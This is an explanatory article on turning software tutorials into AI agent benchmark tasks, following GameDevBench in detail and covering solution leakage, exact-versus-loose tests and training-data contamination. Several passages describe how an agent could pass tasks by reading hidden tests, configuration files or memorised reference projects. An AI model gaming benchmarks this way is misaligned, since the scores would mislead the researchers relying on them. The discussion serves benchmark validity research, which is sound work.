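# Building AI benchmark tasks from tutorials: leakage, grounding in the source, and validity

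## What a benchmark built from tutorials is

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Researchers run different systems on the same problems and compare the scores. Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them take actions such as reading and editing files or running programs, then look at the result and try again. One kind, the computer-use agent, works through the screen, using mouse and keyboard commands.

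Some AI benchmark builders start from tutorials, the videos and web pages that teach people to use software. They turn what a tutorial teaches into tasks (a task is one benchmark item) and write automatic checks to grade the results. Tutorials are plentiful on the web, but each one contains the answer to the tasks built from it.

### The parts of a task

A task has four parts. The instruction states what the solver, usually an agent but sometimes a person, must do. The starting state is the files, software and settings the solver receives. The reference solution is a completed version of the task, which the solver does not see. The tests are automatic checks that determine whether an attempt passes.

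Suppose a video teaches beginners to make a game character walk. The instruction might read: "Give the hero an animation named *walk*, using the eight walking frames in hero.png, and play it while the player holds the right arrow key." The starting state is a game project containing the hero and hero.png, a picture file with rows of small drawings of the hero standing, walking and jumping. The project has no animation yet. The reference solution is the same project with the animation in place. The tests are a short program that opens the solver's project, simulates the key press, and checks that an animation named *walk* plays and contains the right eight drawings.

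The names of these parts vary. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark for the packaged guides that developers give to agents, calls the starting state the "environment", the reference solution the "oracle" and the tests the "verifier". It accepts a task only if the oracle passes every check. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for building 3D games in the Unity game engine, required the reference solution to score 100% and the untouched starting project to score 0%. Together, these two checks show that a solution exists and that the starting state does not already contain a working one. They don't show whether the instruction gives a solver enough information, because whoever wrote the reference solution could already know what the tests check.

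A task's starting state can be a folder or a whole simulated computer. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 everyday computer tasks, uses a simulated computer with files downloaded and programs open, so the agent starts in the middle of somebody's work. The tests then check the state in which the agent leaves the computer. For example, one test reads the browser's stored cookies to check whether Amazon's are gone.

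### Why builders turn to tutorials

Tutorials are one source of realistic software tasks for testing agents. They walk people through common jobs, and many link to the finished project. Public code is a more obvious source, but Chi, Fang and colleagues (2026) thought it a poor fit for *GameDevBench*, their benchmark of video-game development, because repositories can be noisy and badly documented and no group of popular open-source games stood out.

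Tutorials also come in steps, and a step is often about the right size to check. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) therefore searched only pages that a classifier had labelled as tutorials when they extracted 351,000 how-to procedures from 980,000 web pages for *How2Everything*. Such pages contain many commands in a definite order.

The finished project files may be the most useful part of a tutorial. They give the builder a ready-made reference solution, and removing the right pieces from them produces a starting state. Software companies publish such files with their own lessons. *AssistGUI* (Gao, Ji and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of tasks in Windows programs, uses some starting files taken directly from official tutorials.

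A tutorial saves the builder from having to invent a job, but most of the other work remains. Cao, Lei and colleagues (2024) collected 217 source pages from official websites for *Spider2-V*, a benchmark of 494 tasks in professional data software, and still spent roughly four hours on each task. Annotators had to learn the tutorial, write the instruction, program the setup and the tests, and have two colleagues check the result.

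Tutorials also don't cover everything. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, searched the web for tutorials for 360 OSWorld tasks. They found one that covered the whole task and that an annotator could follow to a correct result for 110 of them (31%). They found none for 169 tasks in specialised scientific software. A benchmark that takes all its tasks from tutorials will therefore lean towards what people choose to teach, which is common uses of popular programs.

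### Three roles for a tutorial

A tutorial can be the source of the task idea. For example, an annotator working with Cao and colleagues summarised an official guide to Airflow, a program that runs data-processing jobs on a schedule, in five steps. The annotator built a task from two of the steps, replaced the guide's sample project with another, and added a requirement that the job run at ten every morning. A solver that repeated the guide from memory would set up the wrong project and miss the schedule. Cao and colleagues required at least two such changes in every task, partly to guard against models that had been trained on the source guide.

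A tutorial can also supply the correct answer. In How2Everything, the steps on the web page become the reference, and a language model judges whether the solver's steps differ from it seriously enough to prevent the goal from being achieved. In GameDevBench, the project files that accompany the tutorial serve as the reference.

A tutorial can also be an input that the solver receives along with the instruction. Every AssistGUI task comes with an instructional video. Jang, Li and colleagues (2024) recorded 74 videos for *VideoWebArena*, a benchmark of 2,021 tasks on websites. Of these tasks, 1,621 came from two earlier benchmarks, so their videos were made after the tasks and cannot have been the source of them.

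One tutorial may play all three roles. Li, He and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping Natural Language Instructions to Mobile UI Action Sequences*, built a dataset called PixelHelp from the help pages for Google's Pixel phones. The help page supplied the job, and the model received the page's full text. Annotators followed the same text on a simulated phone, and their recorded taps became the correct answer. The instructions in one item are to open the Settings app, tap "Network & internet", tap "Wi-Fi" and switch it on.

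Whether these four steps give away the solution depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could turn written directions into taps on the right parts of a screen, which a model cannot do without the directions. But if a benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can work out for itself how to switch on Wi-Fi, including the same steps means the score no longer measures that. Leakage is therefore the solver's access to information about the solution that it would not have in the situation the builders want the score to describe, so one cannot tell whether a task leaks by looking at the task alone.

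Each task in Spider2-V has an "abstract" instruction, which states the goal, and a "verbose" one, about five times as long, which spells out the steps. Agents can also consult 11,231 documents from the software makers' websites, on the ground that even senior data scientists look things up. Cao and colleagues reported that the best agent of 2024 completed 14.0% of the tasks, and 16.2% when given a step-by-step plan. The plan helped so little because the model often could not click on the right button.

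Tutorials have helped some later models more. When Nguyen and colleagues gave agents a tutorial for each OSWorld task, with a limit of 15 actions, the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rose from 29.0% to 40.6%. The larger and newer Qwen3.8-27B rose from 57.4% to 60.7%, a gain not far above the variation between runs. Most of these tutorials were unusually close to the task. Where no web page covered a task, the researchers had another language model write a tutorial after seeing the instruction and the opening screen, so that the text could refer to the actual files and menus. The experiment is fair because the tutorials were a declared input. If the same tutorials had been in the starting state without being disclosed, the small model's score would have overstated its unaided ability by nearly 12 percentage points.

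### From help pages to game projects

PixelHelp, from May 2020, is an early, small example of the approach. It holds 187 sets of instructions, each two to eight steps long. Li and colleagues discarded any that required the user to make a choice, such as which app to uninstall, or to press a physical button. They scored a model by comparing its actions with the annotators' recording, and their model reproduced the complete sequence 70.59% of the time. This scoring accepts only one route, and Xie and colleagues later objected that it penalizes correct alternatives. Many newer benchmarks check only the result.

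*MineDojo* (June 2022), a research platform inside the game Minecraft, used YouTube tutorials as a source of ideas for its "creative tasks". In these videos, players narrate and demonstrate ambitious projects. The tasks had no straightforward criterion of success, because it is hard to write a test for a goal such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside".

AssistGUI followed in December 2023, with 100 tasks across nine applications and a video for each. Two more video benchmarks appeared in 2024, and they differ in whether the solver gets the video. *VideoGUI* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws its tasks from YouTube lessons on programs such as Photoshop, but in the main setting the solver sees only a preview of the finished effect and must reconstruct the steps. VideoWebArena, which appeared in October, gives the solver the video.

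The benchmarks of 2026 are larger, and language models do much of the building. Chang and colleagues used a language model to extract the procedures for their benchmark and set aside 7,000 of them for evaluation. For the 333 tasks of GameDevBench, Chi and colleagues had a coding agent produce the first versions from tutorials and their project files, which the agent under test does not receive. PixelHelp gives the solver the whole help page, so there is nothing left to leak. When the tutorial is hidden, any trace of it in the instruction or the starting state may help the solver, and we could not tell from the score. An automatic process that generates hundreds of tasks has many chances to leave such a trace.

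Other builders use tutorials as one source among several. Xie and colleagues (2024) collected OSWorld tasks from tutorials, forums, guidelines and their own experience. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of 146 tasks in scientific software, researchers and an AI assistant can use a tutorial as an "anchor task" and develop new questions set in similar circumstances. For *CADWorld*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 tasks for FreeCAD, a program for designing mechanical parts. They drew on tutorials, documentation, the program's functions and common design work, then added tasks to fill gaps in coverage.

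Zhou and colleagues, who built UnityBench-Mini3D, warn that when a task comes from a tutorial, the tutorial's finished project may already be in a model's training data. For that reason, their six Unity experts planned 77 tasks around development skills, drawing on routine work and commercial games as well as tutorials, and revised each task until all eleven reviewers approved it. This probably lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, since tutorials were still among the sources. It also means that a task with mixed origins can't be checked line by line against its source, as a task built from a single tutorial can, so its claim to be realistic rests on the judgement of the people who wrote and reviewed it.

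### How the conversion can go wrong

A task built from a tutorial can have three faults. It may give away its own solution, for example if the hero's finished *walk* animation is left in a backup folder of the project. It may require something the tutorial never taught, such as a jump that the narrator doesn't mention. This difference between task and source is called drift. The task may also depend on context that the solver lacks. For example, "use the same speed as before" makes sense only to somebody who has watched the video.

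## How GameDevBench turned tutorials into tasks

GameDevBench is a good case to follow from start to finish because Chi and colleagues published the prompts they gave their coding agent and the instructions they gave human reviewers. The version they presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has 333 tasks, up from 132 in the February preprint.

All the tasks use Godot, a free, open-source game engine (the software that runs a game) that comes with an editor for building games. A Godot game consists of scenes, and each scene is a tree of nodes, which do things such as show a picture or detect collisions. People usually add nodes by clicking in the editor, but Godot saves scenes as text, so an agent that only edits files can do the same work. Chi and colleagues chose Godot partly for this reason. They also mention its growing popularity (1,185 Godot games came out on the online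 shop Steam in 2025, up from 770 in 2024) and its resemblance to Unity, the most widely used engine.

### Choosing the tutorials

To qualify, a tutorial had to teach Godot 4 and link to a repository (an online folder of project files) whose licence allows reuse. The reference solution later came from that repository.

Chi and colleagues began with 102 YouTube videos, selected by view count and averaging 29 minutes. For each one, they downloaded the transcript and searched the video's description for a link to the code. They used 57 of the videos and excluded the rest for reasons such as a project that didn't work or a label that gave the wrong version of Godot. A transcript contains only speech, so it leaves out anything the presenter does without comment, such as dragging a node into place. The repository can fill some of these gaps, since it contains the result of the dragging.

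The written tutorials all came from one website, Godot Recipes, which Godot's official documentation lists among its community resources. Chi and colleagues used a script to download 99 lessons with their pictures, had a language model rank them by how suitable they were for making tasks, and kept the top 31. The ranking probably favoured lessons whose results are easy to check automatically. About a third of all the tutorials they kept come from this one site, which has its own conventions for naming and organising things.

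### Drafting the tasks

In the second stage, OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5 family models, turned each tutorial into one or more complete tasks. Chi and colleagues chose Codex mainly for its availability and usage limits, and they noticed no significant difference when they tried other agents, such as Claude Code.

The agent worked from a long written guide. It read the transcript and looked for phrases that describe an action, such as "set the gravity to 980". It then downloaded the repository, ran the project and noted which files depended on which. From these notes it picked tasks small enough to test. A tutorial on platform games, for example, could yield one task on animating the character, another on the controls and a third on building the level out of tiles. Under the guide, a task of one to three steps is easy and one of nine or more is hard.

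The agent then worked roughly backwards from the tutorial's finished project, which it adapted into the reference solution. It wrote the instruction and the tests to go with that solution. To make the starting state, it kept the pictures and enough of the project for the scene to open, and left out the nodes, scripts and settings that the tutorial adds. Finally, it checked that the reference solution passed the tests and the starting state failed them.

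An agent that starts from a finished project can write tasks that it could not solve itself, which is why Chi and colleagues call access to the repository crucial. But because the agent can see the solution, it can easily leave out a detail that a solver would need.

The guide also influenced which parts of a tutorial became tasks. It instructed the agent to focus on adding nodes and adjusting their settings, and described tasks that require looking at images or matching sound to animation as "especially desirable". As a result, the tasks don't evenly represent what the tutorials teach. A lesson that is mostly programming may yield only a task about building the scene that the program needs.

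Chi and colleagues report 202 drafts, an average of 1.3 per tutorial. But they kept only 88 tutorials (57 videos and 31 web lessons), which would make the average 2.3. The average is 1.3 if all 99 web lessons are counted instead of the top 31. They may have divided by the wrong total, or the agent may have drafted tasks from lessons they later dropped. An appendix mentions 117 tutorial transcripts, which matches neither total. The number of released tasks is unaffected, but it is somewhat unclear how many tutorials they came from.

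### Defects in the drafts

Human annotators then examined 41 of the drafts and wrote down every problem they noticed. They found no issues in 43% of them (about 18 tasks), minor issues in 50% (about 20) and major issues in 7% (about 3). Even if the 41 were chosen at random, the true share of drafts without issues could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower.

Chi and colleagues give three examples of minor issues. In some drafts, part of the scene lay outside the camera's view, so a solver who ran the game would not see it. In others, a test checked for something the instruction never requested. The reviewers' directions mention a common form of this, in which the test looks for a node with a particular name that the instruction doesn't give. Some instructions also accidentally referred to other parts of the tutorial, which the solver doesn't have.

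"Minor" describes how much work the repair takes, and a minor issue can still have a large effect on a score. If a test looks for a node called *HeroSprite* and the instruction never mentions that name, an agent can do everything it was asked and still fail. Half the drafts had a minor issue, but not all of these issues would have changed a result. For example, a stray mention of the tutorial may do no harm.

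These percentages describe unrepaired drafts, so they are not an error rate for the released benchmark. They show roughly what a coding agent of that time produced when it had a detailed guide and a working solution to copy from. The general idea of a task was usually sensible and matched the tutorial, but most of the mistakes were in the details that connect an instruction to its tests.

### Repair and review

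Most of the mistakes were small and easy to spot, so in the third stage Chi and colleagues turned the common ones into a checklist and had an agent check every task against it and fix what it found. In the fourth stage, eight people, five of whom had made games, reviewed all the tasks. They corrected unclear or contradictory instructions and tests that were too strict, and removed tasks with other problems.

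The review took under ten minutes per task, compared with roughly four hours of human work per task in Spider2-V. Most of the time saved comes from having an agent draft the tasks, which also gives reviewers much less time to get to know each one.

The reviewers also made variants, which are copies of a task changed so that the correct answer is different. If the original asks for the walking animation from a sheet of drawings, a variant might ask for the running animation, so the agent has to find different drawings on the same sheet. The final benchmark has 154 core tasks and 179 variants.

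If 202 is the right number of drafts, 48 of them (24%) did not become core tasks. This is over three times the share with major issues in the study of 41. The difference may be partly chance, but the reviewers could also skip any task that would take more than about 15 minutes to fix, so they may have dropped some drafts for that reason.

Variants now make up more than half of the benchmark's 333 tasks. They account for most of its growth since February, when it had 115 core tasks and 17 variants. Chi and colleagues designed them to test whether agents understand images, and most agents do worse on the full set than on the core tasks. But a variant shares its project and much of its instruction with the original task. An agent that doesn't know how to set up an animation in Godot will probably fail the original and all its variants for the same reason, so the benchmark provides less evidence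 than 333 independent tasks would.

Chi and colleagues stress that the average GameDevBench solution changes over three times as many lines of code as solutions in earlier software benchmarks, but they describe the tasks as "relatively simple by design" in their plain-language summary for the conference. Both descriptions can be true because about 92 of the 114 lines changed in the average reference solution are in scene files, which the editor writes automatically when somebody clicks and drags. Only 15 are in scripts, which people write as programs. The median solution changes about 48 lines and no scripts.

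The published instructions can be very exact. One task asks for a soldier in a strategy game, with a circular collision shape of radius 14 and a second circle of radius 35 to detect neighbours. The soldier's picture is part of a larger sheet, and the instruction gives its coordinates, so a solver can cut it out without looking at the sheet. Exact instructions make the tests fair, but here they also remove some of the visual work that the benchmark is supposed to require.

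### The isometric crusader

Another published task concerns an animated crusader in an isometric game, which shows the ground at an angle from above. Chi and colleagues don't name the tutorial it came from, but it is very probably KidsCanCode's *8-Directional Movement/Animation* on Godot Recipes, which uses the same set of drawings and the same animation names. That lesson is written, so its text takes the place of a transcript.

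The lesson explains how to make a character face the direction it is moving. The drawings show the crusader standing, running and attacking in eight directions, with a separate image for each frame. KidsCanCode names each animation after an action and a direction. The standing animation that faces right is *idle0*, and the numbers increase clockwise to *idle7*.

Most of the lesson is about the code that chooses among these animations. The code takes the angle from the character to the mouse pointer, rounds it to the nearest 45 degrees and divides it by 45. It then wraps negative results around so that they fall between 0 and 7, and appends the number to the name of the action. Godot measures angles clockwise from the right, so if the pointer is directly below the character, the angle is 90 degrees, the number is 2 and the character plays *idle2*. If the pointer is directly above, the angle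 is −90 degrees and the result is −2, which wraps around to 6. When the player holds down the mouse button, the character moves towards the pointer and plays the matching *run* animation.

The printed code stores the direction in a variable called *angle* but mistakenly reads one called *a* when it picks the animation. A person would quickly guess what the writer meant. An agent that has to produce a working reference solution can rely more safely on the finished project the lesson links to than on the text.

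The task that Chi and colleagues publish is mostly about something else. Its instruction tells the solver to finish the player character in a particular scene file, and the stated goal is to give the character collision and animation. The character is already there as a node of a type that Godot provides for figures moved by code. The solver has to make three kinds of change:

- Switch the character's motion mode to "Floating". This setting suits games seen from above, in which there is no floor to stand on.
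- Add an AnimatedSprite2D, the node that, as Godot's *Creating the player scene* explains, handles a character's appearance and animations. The animations include *idle0* to *idle7*, and the solver has to fill them with the crusader drawings.
- Add a CollisionShape2D, which gives the character an outline. Godot needs the outline to detect when the character touches something.

The task starts with a project containing the unfinished character and the drawings, and the reference solution is the same project with the scene completed. A person would do the work mainly in Godot's animation editor. An agent can get the same result by adding text to the scene file, but it still has to put the right images under each name.

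Chi and colleagues don't print the test code for this task, but their guide requires tests to check that the necessary nodes exist, that they are in the right place in the tree and that important settings have the right values. The tests for the crusader probably check for the two new nodes, the Floating setting and the names of the animations. It is less clear whether they also check that *idle0* contains the right-facing drawings. If they don't, a solver could put the drawings under the wrong names and still pass. According to the paper's error analysis, agents often pick the wrong drawings in this benchmark, so at least some of its tests probably catch such mistakes.

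The task keeps the lesson's drawings and naming scheme but puts less emphasis on the code that chooses a direction. This fits the guide's preference for tasks about nodes and settings. Two of the requirements, the Floating mode and the collision shape, don't appear in the lesson's text. The drafting agent may have taken them from the finished project.

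## When a task gives away its own solution

In the crusader's instruction, Chi and colleagues also ask for a collision rectangle of exactly 66 by 24 pixels at position (7, 44), "so the collider hugs the feet". A person working in the editor would find the feet in the drawing and drag the rectangle over them, but an agent can copy the four numbers without looking at the drawing. That might be leakage, or it might just be a clear description of what the task requires.

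### What counts as leakage

The idea of leakage predates AI agents. In data mining, a program learns from past records to predict a target. Kaufman and colleagues, in *Leakage in data mining* (2012), define leakage as giving the program facts about the target that "should not be legitimately available" to it.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what information a model can legitimately use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. In one example, a study tried to predict which patients have high blood pressure, and its inputs included whether the patient takes drugs for it. This makes the prediction trivial, but a doctor wouldn't have that information for a new patient. The same input would be legitimate in a study predicting which treated patients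 later have a stroke. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that judging whether an input is legitimate takes knowledge of the field, and they ask researchers to justify each input.

A benchmark task has leakage if it gives information about the solution that a person doing the real job would not have. The "real job" is the situation the builders want the score to represent.

Suppose a game studio asks a junior developer to set up the hero's walking animation. The request would include the name *walk*, or the developer could find it in the code that plays the animation. Giving the name in a task's instruction therefore leaks nothing, and without it nobody could know what to produce. But the studio would probably just hand over hero.png and expect the developer to find the walking frames in it. An instruction that lists the frames' positions therefore leaks if the builders want to test whether agents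 understand pictures, but does no harm if they only want to test whether agents can set up an animation in Godot.

A simpler rule would let an instruction describe the intended result but not how to reach it. This works in most cases, such as excluding a list of menu clicks. But it doesn't settle the case of the crusader's rectangle, because the rectangle's position is part of the result and also something the solver could have worked out.

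Asking what a person would know has a weakness too, because builders may imagine a better-informed person than the one who usually does the job. *RealSWE* (2026) provides evidence from ordinary programming, comparing 718 real requests to coding agents with the problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Of the real requests, 64.2% only stated the problem, compared with 2.5% of the benchmark problems, and 8.9% explained how to reproduce it, compared with 66.9% in the benchmarks. *RealSWE* concludes that such benchmarks probably overestimate how well agents do in practice. A real user can answer questions later, though, so the first message doesn't contain everything a developer ends up knowing.

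### How the solution gets into a task

A model may have seen a solution during training, which is contamination. The leaks described here come from the task itself.

The instruction can easily leak the solution, because whoever writes it has the tutorial open. A narrator might say, "Add an AnimatedSprite2D, open the frames panel and select the second row." An instruction that follows this closely gives the solver the steps. Chi and colleagues gave their drafting agent a guide that bans tips, hints and code examples. It allows the agent to name the types of node a solver needs, but not to explain how to use them.

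Some tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 problem reports ("issues") from twelve Python projects, give away their solutions. The agent receives the issue and the project's code, and hidden tests check its fix. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 fixes by an agent running GPT-4 that had passed all the tests. For 82 of them (33%), the issue or the comments below it contained the solution. One issue, from the mathematics library SymPy, included the exact code of the fix. If these 82 are not counted as successes, the agent's success rate falls from 10.9% to 7.4%.

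That agent is long out of date, but the study is still a useful warning about screening. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues that people had checked for vague descriptions and unsuitable tests. Aleithan and colleagues found solutions in the text of 37 of the 112 issues that the agent resolved there, again 33%. Reviewers looking for missing information can easily overlook a solution in the text.

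It is less clear how much the leaks helped, because the main study covered only fixes that passed, and the agent might have solved some of those 82 issues anyway. A developer would also read any fix suggested in the issue, so a suggested fix isn't a leak if the score measures how well agents deal with issues as people report them. But a third of the successes are poor evidence of how well agents find fixes themselves.

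Coding benchmarks also differ in whether they give the agent hints. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compares five and lists two that do. SWE-bench Verified is among the three that don't. A solution that appears only in the comments might therefore reach the agent in one study but not in another.

Finished files in the starting state can give away even more. If the hero's completed animation is in a backup folder, an agent only has to find and copy it. Builders won't catch this by checking that the reference solution passes and the starting state fails. The reference solution passes with or without the backup, and the starting state fails because the tests open only the unfinished scene.

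Chi and colleagues reduced this risk by starting from a fresh project template, into which their drafting agent copied the pictures and other materials it needed. Deleting the answer from a copy of the finished project would be riskier, because the builder would have to find every trace of it, including any in the version history that usually comes with a downloaded repository. Some finished files are not leaks, however. If the game already has an enemy with a working animation, a developer on the real job could learn from it too.

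Explanatory notes can also leak the answer. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build benchmarks of ten tasks each and revise them over ten rounds. In one benchmark, the solver apparently had to judge whether scientists' replies to their reviewers really addressed the criticism. The tasks came with evidence files that should have contained only neutral tables and figures, but one file included the note "This table does NOT include MViT-B or Uniformer-B as requested." The reviewers had evidently asked for results on these two models, so the solver could tell from the note that the reply fell short.

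The solvers reached the maximum score on this benchmark, although the agent that built it had predicted a score below 0.6 out of 1. A very high score can be a sign of a leak, but easy tasks produce one too. Here, a language model reviewing the benchmark found the notes by reading the files. Li, Jin and colleagues present this as a single example, so we can't tell how common such leaks are. The mistake is easy to make when the builder already knows the answer. In a game project, for example, the builder might leave a code comment such as "frames 9 to 16 go here". Some builders now search for giveaways systematically, as in SkillsBench's leakage audit.

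### Tests and configuration files in GameDevBench

Tests often contain the answer, so it is risky to leave them where the solver can read them. For example, a test that checks for a radius of 14 has the number 14 in its code. The GameDevBench guide therefore states that solvers will not have access to the tests or the reference solution, but it also directs the drafting agent to copy the test script into the folder with the starting state.

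That folder has two other revealing files, a configuration file and the checklist from the repair stage. The configuration file stores the instruction, and its template has fields for a transcript excerpt, the nodes the solution should contain, the correct values of key settings, the tutorial's title and the address of its repository. On the checklist, an agent writes down every condition that the tests check. The reference solutions are in a separate folder next to the tasks folder.

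Chi and colleagues were aware of the danger. When their human reviewers had agents try out the tasks, the reviewers were supposed to tell the agents not to open the tests, the configuration file or the checklist, or look outside the current folder. The published prompts for the agents under evaluation don't include these restrictions. They contain the task's instruction, some advice on running Godot and, in some runs, an explanation of how to take screenshots or record video.

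This doesn't show that GameDevBench leaks. The evaluation software may remove the files before the agent starts, which would make a ban unnecessary, but Chi and colleagues don't say whether it does. The agents' mistakes suggest that they didn't routinely read the tests. In the four best-performing setups, 63.4% of failures involved a node that was missing or in the wrong place. The guide requires the tests to check for these errors, so an agent that had read them could have avoided many of these failures. But we can't learn from the failures how other agents succeeded. Logs of the files each agent opened would show whether any of them read the tests.

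### The specification dilemma

Builders can keep tests and configuration files away from the solver. The instruction is harder to deal with, because the solver needs it. The problem can be set out as an argument:

1. An automatic test compares the solver's work with something definite, such as a name, a number or a line of text.
2. A solver should not fail because of a detail that it had no way of knowing.
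3. Every detail that the tests check must therefore be in the instruction, or the solver must be able to work it out from the starting state.
4. The more of these details the instruction states, the less the solver has to work out. In the extreme case, it only has to copy.

If the tests are exact, the builder may have to choose between an unfair task and one that measures less than it should.

Incomplete instructions are a common fault. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) analyses 17 questions that experts had revised in BIXBench, a benchmark on biological data. The experts had fixed 24 faults, 21 of them in the instructions. For example, one question didn't specify which genetic variants to include. Sometimes the reference solution followed one reading of an unclear question, so a solver that chose another sensible reading would get a different answer.

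Chi and colleagues' repair checklist guards mainly against instructions that omit something the tests require. For every condition in the tests, the repairing agent has to quote the part of the instruction that specifies it. The agent also checks details such as names, number formats and spacing. But the checklist doesn't cover whether the instruction gives away too much. The closest item is a check of whether the task requires understanding images or other media.

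The checklist includes an example from a game that shows the player's progress on a quest. The instruction was "Format incremental and timer step text", and the test required the on-screen text to be exactly "Destroy 5 ships 00/05". A solver that wrote "Destroy 5 ships 0/5" would have followed the instruction and still failed, because the two-digit format for the count wasn't in the instruction.

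Chi and colleagues propose two possible repairs. One is to state the format in the instruction: the quest description, a space, the number so far, a slash and the number required, with two digits for each number. The test can then stay as it is. The solver copies the format but still has to connect it to the right values in the game. The benchmark loses little, because the two-digit format is an arbitrary choice that nobody could have worked out, and a designer who cared about it would tell the programmer.

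Stating the crusader's rectangle is a greater loss, because a solver could have found the feet in the drawing. Exact instructions do the most damage when they state something that the solver could have worked out and that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Another example on the checklist falls somewhere in between. The instruction told the solver to connect the quest display to the "signals" of the game's quest manager, the messages it sends when something happens. The test checked for four particular signals, so a solver that connected only two would fail. Chi and colleagues fix this by naming all four in the instruction. A developer could probably have found the signals in the quest manager's code, but wouldn't have known that the display needed all four. An instruction to make the display respond to every change in a quest would also have been clear, and the solver would still have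 had to find the signals itself.

The other repair for the quest text is to make the test accept any reasonable format. This allows a shorter instruction, but somebody has to decide which formats are reasonable. A test that looks for the numbers 0 and 5 would accept "0/5", "00/05" and "0 of 5". It would also accept "Destroy 5 ships 0", which leaves out the total, because the description already contains a 5. And it would reject "5 ships left", a sensible way to show the same progress.

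### Testing what the game does

One reply to the dilemma is that a test can run the game and check what happens instead of comparing details like these. In the quest example, the test could destroy a ship and check that the displayed count changes from 0 to 1. The instruction would then only have to specify that the display should keep count.

Godot allows tests of this kind. Chi and colleagues mention checking whether an object is in the camera's view and whether two objects have touched. One of their published tasks asks for a scene with five balls near the surface of water, all visible. The instruction gives only a range of heights for the balls, so the solver has to decide where to put them. But it gives the camera's exact position, (−4.269, 0.54, −3.258), and a field of view of 70.9 degrees, which probably come from the tutorial's finished project. If the tests checked only that the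 balls are visible, the solver could also choose where to put the camera.

GameCraft-Bench, a set of 140 Godot tasks, requires complete games and evaluates them by how they behave in play. The solver must therefore make many more decisions than if a task requested one node with a particular radius.

Tests of behaviour still need some exact details. To read the count on the screen, a test must first find the right piece of text, most easily by looking for a node with an agreed name. That is probably why the crusader's instruction ends by specifying names for the two new nodes, though such names give away very little.

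The greater risk is that a loose test accepts bad work. SWE-bench's tests run the repaired code, yet Aleithan and colleagues judged that 78 of the 251 passing fixes (31%) were wrong, incomplete or in a different part of the code from the real fix. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) reports that a second study, UTBoost, independently found similar problems. Success rates fall by more than half once researchers exclude both leaked solutions and weak tests. A builder who loosens a test to keep the instruction short therefore has to check that wrong solutions still fail.

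### Showing the goal instead of describing it

Builders can also show the solver a picture of the result they want, which can be exact without naming the tools or the steps. In VideoGUI, Lin and colleagues tried both pictures and words on the same tasks. The benchmark has 86 full tasks, averaging 22.7 actions each. The models had to list the main stages of the work, and GPT-4-Turbo scored their lists from 0 to 5 against the stages that human annotators had recorded.

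Models scored an average of 0.49 when they saw only a preview of the finished effect, and 2.37 when they received a text description instead. The second average includes three models that can't process images, but the six models that did both still averaged 2.26 with the text. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.86 with the preview and 2.68 with the text.

The people who wrote the descriptions had just reproduced the effects, so their wording may identify a technique that a viewer would have to recognise from the preview. Whether this is a leak depends again on the job. Someone copying an effect they saw online has only the preview, while an assistant may get an explanation from a colleague.

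The gap may also reflect weak vision. With both the preview and the text, the six models averaged 1.97, lower than with the text alone. If they had understood the previews well, adding them shouldn't have lowered the score. The models are from 2024, and the gap may be much smaller for current ones. Testing people on the same two versions would help show how much of the gap comes from the text, since people can see the previews without difficulty.

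## When the tutorial is in the training data

Even if a builder removes every hint from the instruction and the starting state, a model may have already learned the solution during training. This is called contamination, and tasks built from tutorials are especially exposed to it. For example, the tutorials behind GameDevBench and the finished projects that its reference solutions came from were on the public web before the tasks existed.

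### Degrees of contamination

GameDevBench's crusader task probably comes from a written lesson by KidsCanCode. From the lesson alone, a model could learn the animation names, *idle0* to *idle7*, and how to choose among them from an angle, but it would still have to build the scene itself.

The finished project linked in the lesson would reveal much more. Its scene file records which drawings belong to which animation, so a model that remembered the file could write out most of the reference solution.

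The most serious case is a model trained on the benchmark's own task, including the tests. It could have learned both what the tests check and what they don't. If the crusader's tests never check the drawings, such a model could skip that part of the work and still pass.

*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025), a study of 83 software-engineering benchmarks, defines contamination more narrowly. It counts an item as leaked only if the training data contain an exact copy or something equivalent in meaning. A tutorial that teaches the same job would probably fall into its category "related but not duplicates", which it doesn't count. This definition suits benchmarks of short coding exercises, but it would miss two of the three ways a model could have been exposed to the crusader.

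### Recall and tuning

A developer can also raise a model's score without training on the test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses "benchleaking" for training data that contain the test items, and "benchmaxxing" for tuning a model towards a benchmark without using those items. For example, a developer might generate thousands of Godot tasks from other tutorials and train a model on them. The model might become better at Godot in general, or it might just learn habits that suit the benchmark, such as using the node names its tests usually check for.

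If a model writes out test material word for word without being given it in the prompt, that is a distinctive sign of recall. Tuning is harder to prove because its usual sign, a high score that falls when researchers alter the tasks, would also result from recall.

### The argument that popular tutorials inflate scores

The worry about tutorial-built benchmarks can be set out as five premises:

1. The tutorial, its finished project or the task was public before the model's training ended.
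2. The training data included it.
3. The model memorised the useful parts.
4. The task is close enough to the original for those parts to help.
5. The model passes the task with them and would have failed without them.

If all five premises hold for a task, the model gets credit it wouldn't otherwise have earned. Recall raises the benchmark's score by the share of tasks where this happens. Most of the evidence concerns one or two premises at a time, and nearly all of it comes from benchmarks built from public code or exam-style questions.

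Publication dates are usually easy to check. Most popular tutorials for established software are older than the newest models. SWE-bench, the benchmark of real problem reports, is in the same position. According to Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Aleithan and colleagues found that 94% of its issues predate the training cutoffs of the most common models. (A cutoff is the date after which a model's training data stop.)

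### Public material that never entered the training data

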